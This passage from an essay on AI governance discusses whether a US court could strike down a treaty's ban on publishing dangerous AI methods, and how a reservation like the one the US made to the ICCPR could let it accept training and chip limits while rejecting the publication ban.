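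A treaty might still affect how judges weighed the danger. If a hundred governments had agreed that a method could lead to catastrophe, the Justice Department would have better evidence of a compelling interest than its own experts alone could provide. The department would still have to prove that suppressing this paper was necessary.

If an American court struck down the publication ban, the United States would be in breach of the treaty, because a country's own constitution is not normally an excuse under international law. Negotiators can avoid this with a reservation, a statement that a country does not accept part of a treaty. The United States made one in 1992 when it joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires countries to prohibit propaganda for war, and so accepted no duty to restrict speech that its Constitution protects. With a similar reservation,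 it could accept the MIRI draft's limits on training and chips but refuse the ban on publishing. China and the other parties would then have to decide whether American acceptance of those limits was worth having if American scientists could still publish better ways to get around them.
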